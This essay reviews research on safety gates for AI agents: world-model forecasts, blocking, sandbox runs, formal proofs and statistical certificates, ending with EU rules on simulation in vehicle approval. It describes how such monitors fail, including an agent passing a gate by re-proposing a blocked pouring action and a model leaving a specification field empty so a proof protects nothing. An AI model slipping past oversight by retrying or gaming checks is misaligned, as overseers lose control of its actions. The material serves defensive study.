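A world model can look accurate and still be a poor guard. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful. A model that predicts "safe" every time is right 98% of the time and catches none of them. The more useful measure is recall, the share of harmful actions that the model flags:

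$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful actions flagged}}{\text{all harmful actions}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy and recall of seven models' forecasts on recorded runs. Models with high accuracy often had weak recall, and some with lower accuracy caught harmful actions more consistently. The forecasts also often failed to identify the policy that an action would break. Supplying the full policies for the task could improve recall and help models identify which policies would be broken. This helps somewhat, because developers can usually supply the policies even when they can't improve the model.

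The researchers also asked for forecasts of later actions, up to the sixth in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks, counting the current action as the first. Several models' recall dropped sharply after the first action, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly steady recall when it judged the later action directly.

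This test is harder in one respect than previewing a fixed plan, because the forecaster saw only the current action and had to guess what the agent would do next. Some of its errors were therefore about the agent rather than the environment. If the agent commits to a list of steps in advance, as with the twelve files in the shared folder, the forecaster doesn't have to guess the steps, but it can still be wrong about what each one does.

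### Decisions that do not depend on the forecast

If forecasts make agents safer because of their content, corrupting that content should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the blocking gate in the office tasks by replacing the explanation with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

The researchers replaced the explanation and removed the guidance but kept the forecast's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could presumably still stop the right actions. The result suggests that Qwen became safer because the gate stopped risky actions, and that the explanation mainly helped it find another way to do the job. Similarly, in the SafePred test, removing the guidance about individual actions reduced completion but not compliance, although removing the guidance about the overall plan reduced both.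 GLM responded much as Qwen did, but Gemini became less safe and less productive without a proper explanation, so the text does matter for some models.

In another condition, the researchers inverted the forecasts, so the gate allowed actions the world model predicted to be risky and blocked those it predicted to be safe. They also tried replacing the forecasts with a sandbox run of each proposed action, and the software checked the result against the safety rules. The figures below are safety and completion scores.

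| Acting model | Normal forecast | Inverted forecast | Sandbox run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three models got higher safety scores with inverted forecasts than with normal ones. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted gate stops nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing crosses few boundaries. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in guard models and their benchmarks, which mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. An agent can therefore look safe even if it fails to take a required action, such as warning a customer about a leak.

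A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score. Qwen's normal gain of 8.3 points in safety came with a loss of only 1.2 points in completion, so inactivity is unlikely to explain it. GLM gained 10.1 points in safety but lost 8.4 in completion, so some of its gain may come from doing less work. A gate that stopped the same number of actions at random would have helped separate safer choices from inactivity, but none of the conditions included one.

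The sandbox runs are the best test of whether better evidence would solve the problem, because they show what an action does in the copied state. Qwen and GLM were no safer with sandbox runs than with forecasts. For Gemini, sandbox runs raised safety by 10 points and completion slightly, so inaccurate forecasts seem to have been a large part of the problem for that model.

Violations remained for all three. A sandbox run covers one action and whichever safety checks are available, but some harms come from a combination of steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine on its own, but together they expose confidential data.

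Other work suggests that a guard can learn to use a forecast's contents. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict where a run was heading and to judge whether it was safe. During training, they rewarded its predictions for matching what happened and for leading to correct judgements. Attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time with this guard, averaged over three benchmarks. The rate rose to 12.3% when they removed the prediction step from the finished guard, and it was 14.9% for a version that had never learned to predict. Replacing the guard's prediction with a summary of the true future lowered the rate from 7.2% to 5.2%.

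Some of the rise to 12.3% may come from removing an input the guard was trained with. But true futures worked better than predicted ones, so the contents of the futures evidently mattered too. Training may explain the difference from the office-task results, since Zhao and colleagues gave forecasts to agents that hadn't been trained to use them.

### When a model judges its own proposal

Using the same model to propose actions and forecast their effects is convenient, but the model may miss the same harms in both roles. Suppose it can recognise 80 of the 100 harmful actions that might come up in some job. It avoids those 80 when it acts, but it sometimes proposes one of the other 20, and its forecast then misses the harm. A gate that relies on these forecasts never stops a harmful action, even though the model would score 80% recall in a test on all 100. A separate forecaster with the same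 recall but independent errors would catch 16 of the 20 on average.

Wang and colleagues make the general point that a world model must be sufficiently independent of a system to provide evidence about it. Shared data and internal representations can make the two fail together.

Zhao and colleagues tested the worry by keeping Qwen as the agent and changing the world model. Blocking raised the safety score from 78.8 to 81.5 with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the forecaster, and from 77.4 to 81.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are smaller than the 8.3 points Qwen gained with its own forecasts, but they should be larger if the worry is correct. SeerGuard's results show no sign of the problem either. Its world model started from the same base model as the Qwen3-VL agent, yet it cut that agent's harmful completions about as much as it cut those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

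One explanation is that agents often propose actions they could have recognised as harmful. An agent in the middle of a task may not consider the risk of its next step until it is asked directly, and it can then catch the mistake even from its own forecast. If so, the 20 actions in the example account for a smaller share of the harm than assumed in the argument.

Independence may still matter. The test covered only one acting model and two alternative forecasters, and models from different developers may share blind spots because they learn from similar data. Researchers also can't tell from total scores whether a harmful action got through because both models failed to recognise it. They would have to compare the two models' misses action by action, particularly on actions the agent proposes.

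A different problem arises when the agent can try again. If the gate misses a harmful action with probability $m$ each time, and the errors are independent, then the chance that at least one of $k$ harmful proposals passes is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

With $m = 0.1$ and five attempts, that is 41%. An agent can get past the gate without trying to, simply by proposing variations of the same bad idea.

Something close to this happened in one household run. The gate stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and suggested switching the strip off. The simulation didn't support that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its forecast still mentioned the live strip. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. A gate needs to check each revision again because the action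 may have changed, but it should probably also keep a record of why it refused the previous version.

### Advice, vetoes and the cost of each

These results give little support to advisory forecasts that an agent consults only when it chooses. Optional forecasts lowered Qwen's safety score by 3.4 to 5.9 points across all three world models. Developers could instead run the forecast automatically and pass on only the warnings, so that the agent gets no false reassurance. That seems worth testing, though compulsory simulation doesn't reliably help, which is a reason to expect modest gains. A human engineer might make better use of the same forecast.

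The case for blocking is stronger, at least in office-type work. Blocking seems to work best when the gate returns the reason and lets the agent try another action, as SafePred does. Engineers could also check only the actions that are hard to undo, which would save tokens and avoid delaying harmless work.

Prediction doesn't inherently require much computation either. Lin and colleagues replaced the language model with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the task and predicts how risky the next state will be. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. In live tests, the network had a safety rate of 73% and kept 90% of task utility. But it produces risk scores rather than descriptions of what would go wrong, so it gives the agent much less help in finding a safer action.

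A forecast that is reliable enough to veto an action may still be far too unreliable to release one by itself. Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard's world model on 204 complete recorded runs, half of them unsafe. Their figures imply that it missed 21 of the 102 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 41 of the 102 safe ones. At those error rates, if one run in a hundred were unsafe, about one in 290 of the runs it passed would be unsafe. In the earlier example of a file worth a thousand hours of work, a preview could release the deletion only if fewer than about one in a thousand of the actions it passed were unsafe.

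## What proofs and statistical bounds can certify about a plan

A better world model than SeerGuard's might be reliable enough to release an irreversible action, but someone would have to show that first. A certificate is a checkable proof or statistical bound that an action meets a safety condition under stated assumptions. Certificates are the best argument for letting a preview release an action, because people who don't trust the agent can check the evidence themselves.

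### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe. For example, testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users still got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They propose requiring a separate program to approve an AI system's outputs and to back its approval with a mathematical guarantee.

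The scheme has three components: a mathematical world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound that others can audit. For a plan $\pi$, a world model $M$ and a specification $\varphi$, the guarantee has the form

$$P_M(\pi \text{ violates } \varphi) \le p,$$

where $p$ is zero if the verifier finds a complete proof.

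In the shared-folder example, $M$ could be a record of which programs read which files, together with the company's retention rules. The specification could require that every program still runs and that no file under a retention rule is deleted. The verifier would then certify deleting the old build outputs but not the 2019 invoices. If nobody had recorded the script that reads the logs every quarter, the verifier would also certify deleting the logs. The proof would still be correct, because it is about the record, and the record lists nothing that reads the logs.

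Dalrymple and colleagues include this limit in their definition, which guarantees safety only "with respect to the world model". If the model may be wrong at each step, their calculation matches the earlier bound on simulation error. In the earlier example of 20 steps with a 1% error each, the risk could therefore be about 18% even with a flawless proof.

Some things, especially people, are too complicated to predict. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should have to prove the plan safe under each one. An engineer who suspects that some script reads the logs could add that possibility to the model, and the verifier would then not certify the deletion. But if the model allowed for every possible behaviour, the verifier could certify almost no plans.

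The value of a guarantee also depends on how each component is built. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (a proof that the specification holds in every possible world). A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and the language models in SafePred and SeerGuard probably belong there. Models that experts have fully audited are at level 3. On a similar scale for verifiers, a standard set of tests is at level 2 out of 10, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier must at least be able to work out how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't covered.

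### When the model leaves something out

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) generalizes the case of the missing script, arguing that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the available world models are wrong in some basic way. It adds that verifying one fixed pair of policy and model doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning, since later experience may lead it to settle into harmful behaviour. Errors can also arise outside the model's predictions, and Wang and colleagues list observations, memory and execution among the sources.

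*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often automatically written models are wrong. Five language models each turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times per game. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict audit of whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference model. When the published scores are averaged, the generated models reproduced about 43% of the reference structure, and only about 35% of their content was justified by the reference.

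Some of the mismatches are probably harmless. For example, the comparison can penalise a model for splitting one state into two, even if nothing important changes. But it covered only the first three moves, so it could have missed later differences. Djaffal and colleagues found that the main error was added structure. Added structure might only make a verifier more cautious, but missing structure, which was also common, could make it approve something harmful.

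Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to seriously endanger humanity, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This argument doesn't help much with ordinary agents, which can do harm, such as deleting the wrong folder, without predicting anything. Even if a very capable system contains an accurate model, people may be unable to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

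They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a proof to an unexplained forecast. But whether the proof is good enough to authorize an action depends on how likely the world model is to have left something out.

As another option, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs, and handing control to a simpler, trustworthy backup when they appear. This makes sense for a self-driving car, which makes a long series of small decisions and can pull over. But like checking the real state between steps, it does little for a single irreversible deletion.

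Engineers could also certify only the parts of a model that a plan relies on. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a policy that isn't optimal can't keep its relative failure rate below a fixed level on every goal, however long, so they test one transition at a time. They give the agent goals that involve repeating an action up to $n$ times and reaching a particular next state a set number of times. From the agent's choices, they work out the probability $\hat P$ that it implicitly assigns to the transition. If the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error is bounded by

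$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

Even for a perfect agent, getting the bound down to one in a thousand takes goals with about 500 repetitions. More importantly, the algorithm needs the true probability $P$ as an input to decide whether to issue the certificate. So it can test what an agent knows about an environment researchers already understand, but it can't measure how risky an unfamiliar action is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a learned model with a measurable error, which is closer to what a verifier would need, but the proposal is mostly a research agenda.

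### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of research with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed using advanced AI to help people build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would make other AI systems safe to use. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. Gatekeepers would then have been used to permit AI deployment on a very large scale.

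The programme changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of those abilities, so ARIA cancelled the funding competition and decided to build a broader set of tools for those models to use. The leading idea for a test case was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

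Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new aims in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce software and hardware with proofs of correctness. It is starting with cybersecurity, and control systems for things like energy grids may follow as the tools improve. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

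ARIA says it changed focus because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change isn't evidence that the mathematics failed. But the new focus is also the area where world models are easiest to write, since a programming language has defined rules. Proofs about software also have a good record. In an American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

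Proofs also now take much less effort to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that an AI system proved key security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. When the researchers gave the system older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible while they remained.

Making proofs easier to produce solves only the verification part of the problem. Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to audit those carefully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes them as still challenging to construct.

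### Proofs about the action interface alone

A proof can be useful without modelling the wider world. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) study the software that receives an agent's requests and carries them out. They assume the AI could send any request, and prove that the software still never produces a forbidden effect. The guarantee doesn't depend on the AI being honest, well trained or limited in ability.

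The proof uses a policy $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$, which is true if action $a$ in state $s$ is allowed to produce effect $e$ and lead to state $s'$. Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified design of the software obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then show that the starting state of the program's detailed model corresponds to the design's starting state, and that each step of the model corresponds to an allowed step of the design. By induction, every run of the program matches some run of the design, so every effect in the run obeys the policy.

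They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using an interface with four kinds of action. The agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, may use only approved tools, and must stop after a set number of steps. A proof checker verified each path through the program in about two seconds.

For the shared folder, engineers could prove in this way that an agent will never delete anything from the invoices directory, without having to predict what would happen if it did. But the same method couldn't establish that deleting the logs is harmless, because that depends on a script outside the interface. It also doesn't cover harms that depend on the meaning of what an agent writes, such as deception and manipulation. If the approved list includes email, a proof can show that messages go only to permitted recipients, but not that the messages are true.

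The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. Bugs in the operating system can break this assumption, as can code that bypasses the interface. The assumption is still much easier to check than a claim about everyone who might need a file. Engineers can also weaken the guarantee by making the interface too general. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", a proof that the agent only takes permitted actions rules out very little.

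Even a small policy can fail to cover what it should. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications from a template of safety properties. In one test, the template had no field for the program's important effects. A model with access to the program's code left the nearest field empty, so the safety property about that field was trivially true. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks and the final proof succeeded, even though that property protected nothing.

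Where a written policy captures everything that matters, a proof that software enforces the policy is a strong argument for letting that software release actions automatically. Reading a file inside a permitted folder is probably such a case. The permission comes from whoever wrote the policy. No preview is involved, so the argument doesn't apply to actions that are acceptable only because of their predicted consequences.

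### Safe plans that a verifier cannot certify

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe action. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let $x$ describe a situation, an action and a policy, and let $P(x)$ mean that the action complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system, once $n$ is large enough, there is no $x$ for which the system can prove

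$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove statements of the form $K(x) > n$ for arbitrarily large $n$. Given such an $n$, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one showing $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, then print that $x$. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so for large $n$ it would be shorter than $n$. But then $x$ has a description shorter than $n$, which contradicts $K(x) > n$.

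Hasan concludes that a fixed verifier can't certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity. The theorem doesn't support this in general, because it only rules out proving that an action is both compliant and complex, and a verifier doesn't need to prove complexity. If the policy is to delete nothing from the invoices directory, a program can check a list of a million random file names to be deleted, one at a time, and the record of that check is a proof of compliance.

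Turing's result on the halting problem limits what a verifier can certify about policies on what a program will ever do. For example, no sound verifier can certify every script that would never delete an invoice, however long it ran. Hasan proposes that each action come with its own proof, so that the verifier doesn't have to search for one. This doesn't help if the proof system contains no proof for that action.

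This limit makes a sound verifier less useful but not less safe, because the verifier refuses any plan it can't certify, even a safe one. The agent can often rewrite a refused plan in a form that is easier to check, such as an explicit list of files instead of a script that selects them. In an emergency, however, a refusal can itself cause harm.

### Acting only if every plausible world is safe

A statistical certificate allows a small chance of error, so it requires less certainty about the world. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes one for agents that rely on stored notes, which may be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker. Before a risky action, the software lists possible "worlds", each a different set of answers to the questions that affect whether the action is safe. It discards worlds that contradict firm evidence and gives each remaining world $\omega$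 a score $s(\omega)$, with higher scores for worlds that fit the evidence less well.

The software keeps the worlds that score no higher than a threshold $\kappa$, which the developers set using past cases where they know the truth. Suppose they have 99 such cases and will accept a 5% chance of error, so $\alpha = 0.05$. They look up the score of the true world in each case and set $\kappa$ to the 95th smallest. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and nothing singles it out, its true world is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. There is then at most a 5% chance that it scores above $\kappa$. Writing $W$ for the set of worlds the software keeps and $\omega^\star$ for the true world,

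$$P(\omega^\star \in W) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The agent may act only if the action is safe in every world in $W$. If such an action turns out to be unsafe, the true world can't have been in $W$, so

$$P(\text{unsafe action}) \le P(\omega^\star \notin W) \le \alpha.$$

This assumes that the true world was on the original list. If it is missing with probability $\beta$, and the software otherwise keeps it with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the bound becomes

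$$P(\text{unsafe action}) \le \beta + (1-\beta)\alpha \le \alpha + \beta.$$

Developers can choose $\alpha$, but they can't reduce $\beta$ by calibrating the scores more carefully. This is the omitted-variable problem again, although here the bound includes a separate term for it.

Akewar and Ranjan give the example of an agent that has to delete some temporary files and email a note that it has finished. According to its notes, the folder `/work/run/latest` is disposable and a certain address is the approved recipient. In one possible world, both notes are correct. In another, somebody has since started storing shared results in the folder, so deleting it would be harmful. In a third, an attacker planted the address or a newer one has replaced it, so sending the email would be unsafe. If the software treats all three worlds as possible, the agent is not allowed to delete the folder or send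 the email.

The agent can then look for evidence that rules out possible worlds. It can check who owns the folder and whether its path now points somewhere else, which would show whether the folder has become a shared store. Looking up the recipient in the company directory would answer the question about the address. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not answer either question, because the user may not know that the folder has changed. After the checks, the agent might be able to send the email, move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them, or refer the decision to a person.

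Dry runs and sandbox runs can also serve as these checks. This gives previews a sensible role in permitting an action, because a good preview can rule out possibilities that block the action, though it doesn't release the action directly. The software estimates how many blocking worlds each check would rule out relative to the resources it uses, and picks the check with the highest estimate.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with three to six possible worlds per task. They repeated the experiment ten times, using 2,000 tasks for calibration and 4,000 for testing each time. The true world was always one of the possible worlds, the checks always gave correct answers, and they set $\alpha$ to 5%.

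| Method | Tasks ending in an unsafe action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Decline to act if the scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

A single random check achieves most of the fall in unsafe actions from 41.2% to 2.6%, and the certificate roughly halves the unsafe actions that remain. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the list in about 10% of tasks, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, which is below the bound of 15.1% but about four times the earlier 2.6%. Nobody knows how often a real system would leave out the true world, and the researchers don't claim that their figures would carry over to real agents.

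The bound is also easy to misread, because it limits the share of all tasks that end in an unsafe action, not the share of certified actions that are unsafe. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of tasks, so the 2.5% of tasks that ended in an unsafe action amounts to 5.3% of the actions it took, slightly above $\alpha$. The 5.3% figure is the relevant one for the decision about the thousand-hour file.

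Meeting the one-in-a-thousand standard ($\alpha = 0.001$) would require at least 999 past cases with known answers. If there are fewer, the published formula uses the highest score, and the guarantee is weaker than it appears. With 200 cases, for example, it only ensures that the software keeps the true world 200 times out of 201.

As with errors in simulation, the risk adds up over a long plan. Developers can divide the total risk among the actions, but then each needs a much smaller $\alpha$ and more calibration data. Akewar and Ranjan also suggest certifying again after every action that changes the state, since a certificate may be out of date by then.

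Finally, someone has to define which actions are safe in which worlds. If that definition wrongly allows deleting shared results, the software can certify the deletion even when it has correctly identified the folder as shared. Akewar and Ranjan say their code isn't a production safety layer and shouldn't be used to justify high-impact actions without validation and oversight specific to the field.

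### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Developers can also measure how far a simulator is from reality and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots, using a method called prediction-powered inference. They run a small number $n$ of trials both in reality and in simulation, under matching conditions, and a much larger number $N$ in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is the real result of trial $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the estimate of real performance is

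$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the average result in simulation, and the second corrects it by the average difference in the paired trials.

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further trials, the developers run the same task in both the simulator and the real system. Three succeed in simulation but fail in reality, and the other 47 have the same result in both. The correction is $-3/50$, or $-6$ percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 89%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives a margin of

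$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{50} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000}} \approx 0.067,$$

or about 7 points either way.

Almost all of this 7-point margin comes from the 50 paired trials, so a million simulated runs would barely reduce it. The simulator still helps, because at an 89% success rate, 50 real trials alone would give a margin of about 9 points, and reaching 7 would take about 83. It helps because the simulated and real results usually agree. If they were unrelated, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 11 points, and the developers would do better to ignore the simulator. Badithela and colleagues found that simulation saved 20–25% of real trials in their robot experiments, but they also report a case where simulation differed too much from reality to help.

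The approximation isn't reliable with only three disagreements. An exact calculation for 3 out of 50 allows a true disagreement rate from about 1% to 17%, so the real success rate could be as low as 78%. With no disagreements, the approximate margin would shrink to 1.4 points, which is too small because 50 trials can't rule out a disagreement rate of 5%. Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem with intervals that are valid for any number of trials, although these tend to be wider. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same paired method to robots that handle objects.

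Both kinds of interval assume that the developers chose the paired trials at random from the situations the system will face. If they ran real trials of only the easy tasks, the correction would be too small. The result is also an average, so an 89% success rate might help an owner decide whether to allow a class of actions, but it doesn't identify which runs will fail.

For software agents, the paired trials would compare sandbox runs with live ones, and the live runs are a problem if failures are irreversible. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand plans with a good preview do harm, developers would need about 3,000 live runs of such plans without any harm. If the preview is less reliable than they hope, they will lose files during the trials. Full backups could limit that damage, but they can't reverse emails or payments. Paired trials therefore seem most useful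 for frequent actions whose failures are modest and recoverable. Some regulators have their own standards for when a simulation is credible enough to rely on.

### When conditions change after calibration

SafeCommit and the paired trials both depend on the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. A tool update or a new group of users can break this assumption, and so can the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles could stop being a good guide if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive.

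Akewar and Ranjan recommend recalibrating when tools, policies or tasks change, and monitoring whether the set of possible worlds the software keeps still includes the true one. They would also calibrate each kind of action separately, so that a threshold based on reversible file edits doesn't govern financial transactions. Recalibrating helps with gradual change, but it can take time to learn which past actions were harmful. The quarterly script, for example, might not fail until three months after the agent deletes the logs. During that delay, Akewar and Ranjan suggest relying on staged execution and human review, which means going back to a preview that only advises or blocks.

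Attackers are harder to guard against because they can look for cases that the calibration data doesn't cover. A 5% error rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often someone who has studied the system can fool it. Proofs about the action interface avoid this weakness because they cover every request an agent could make. Engineers could use a proof to rule out the worst actions, such as deleting from the invoices directory, and rely on statistical certificates only for the rest.

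## Where regulators already accept simulation as evidence

Previews can be wrong in many ways, but regulators in several fields still count simulation towards permission. Carmakers can use simulated tests to help get a driverless vehicle approved, medical device companies can submit simulations to the US regulator, and experienced pilots can qualify on a new type of airliner in a simulator before ever flying it. In each field, someone must first show that the simulator is good enough for that purpose.

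### Why driverless cars need simulated tests

EU vehicle law relies on type-approval, in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements (European Union, 2024). An annex to *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lists simple requirements, such as the dimensions of steps and handholds, for which the authority accepts calculations.

Driving is much harder to calculate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or while parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it is no more dangerous than a human-driven vehicle doing a comparable job. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of a target, though manufacturers may justify a different one (Ciuffo,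 Dona and colleagues, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, 2024).

Nobody could demonstrate that by test driving alone. If deaths occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To show with 95% confidence that $\lambda$ is below $10^{-7}$ per hour, the manufacturer would need

$$t \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 30 \text{ million hours}$$

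without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would take about five and a half years, and a software update could make the result out of date. Simulated hours are cheap, but thirty million of them show only that the simulated car is safe in the simulated world.

### What an assessor asks about the simulator

In a guide from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo and colleagues write that a simulator can support type-approval only with sound proof that its results can replace those of real tests. The regulation's term for examining this proof is "credibility assessment". The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which the authority reviews.

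The handbook has to explain what the simulated tests are for and how the manufacturer will use the results. It also has to relate the simulator to the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions the automated system is designed for, such as a particular area, type of weather or time of day. The assessment then sets limits on how the manufacturer may use the simulator. For example, results from a simulator validated on dry roads shouldn't count as evidence about snow.

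The manufacturer validates the simulator by comparing it with real measurements, such as how often the sensors detect an object, where the vehicle is at each moment and when it starts to brake. This resembles the paired trials used for robots. The regulation also requires the validation scenarios to be good enough that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. This seems hard to prove fully, but some extrapolation is unavoidable, because a simulator that covered only scenarios already tested on a track would add nothing.

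The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, then work out how much it could change the result. Suppose a simulated car stops 50 centimetres short of a pedestrian, but errors in tyre grip and sensor delay could shift that by 80 centimetres either way. A real car might then hit the pedestrian even though the simulated one passed the test. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty, so here they might require a simulated gap of at least 80 centimetres. Software agents' previews rarely include such a margin.

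Manufacturers must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, and be able to trace each result to its version. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest rating the changes between releases on a scale from 0 to 4, borrowed from NASA. A nearly identical release scores 4, while a new model or one with major changes scores 1.

The staff who validate and use the simulator need documented training, and Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that it cover how to recognise unrealistic results. Training matters because people can misuse even an accurate preview. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that Kubernetes' dry run never looks up the software image might well take a successful dry run as proof that the image exists.

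How much of this assessment a simulator has to go through depends on the assessor's view of how badly a wrong result could hurt people and how much the results influence the driving system. Some simulators need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for the rest.

The weak point is that manufacturers choose most of the measures and thresholds, although they have to justify them. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that virtual tests vary too much for one set of thresholds to suit them all. They also say that validation alone isn't enough, because it covers a limited range and real data are hard to get, so the assessment also looks at staff and record-keeping. But good records don't make a simulator accurate. The authority has to review the documents, but physical tests of the simulator are optional. A credibility assessment is therefore an expert judgement, and it gives much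 less assurance than the proofs and statistical bounds that researchers want for AI agents.

### The tests that must still be physical

Perhaps for this reason, the regulation forbids type-approval based solely on computer simulations. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track or on real roads, leaving out any that fall outside the vehicle's operational design domain. They include the following:

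- The vehicle keeps to its lane for at least five minutes, including with another vehicle close beside it.
- It avoids a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h.
- It follows a vehicle that brakes hard to a standstill, and copes with others that cut in.
- It does not brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.
- It handles junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and, where relevant, motorway toll stations.

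The test for harmless objects checks for false alarms, which few AI guardrail benchmarks give as much weight. The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, so a manufacturer can't simply tune the vehicle to a known test.

A few dozen physical tests can reveal large errors in a simulation, such as a simulated camera that detects pedestrians the real one misses, but they can't show that deaths occur less than once in ten million hours. Most of the evidence about rare events has to come from simulation and from experience after the vehicle goes on sale.

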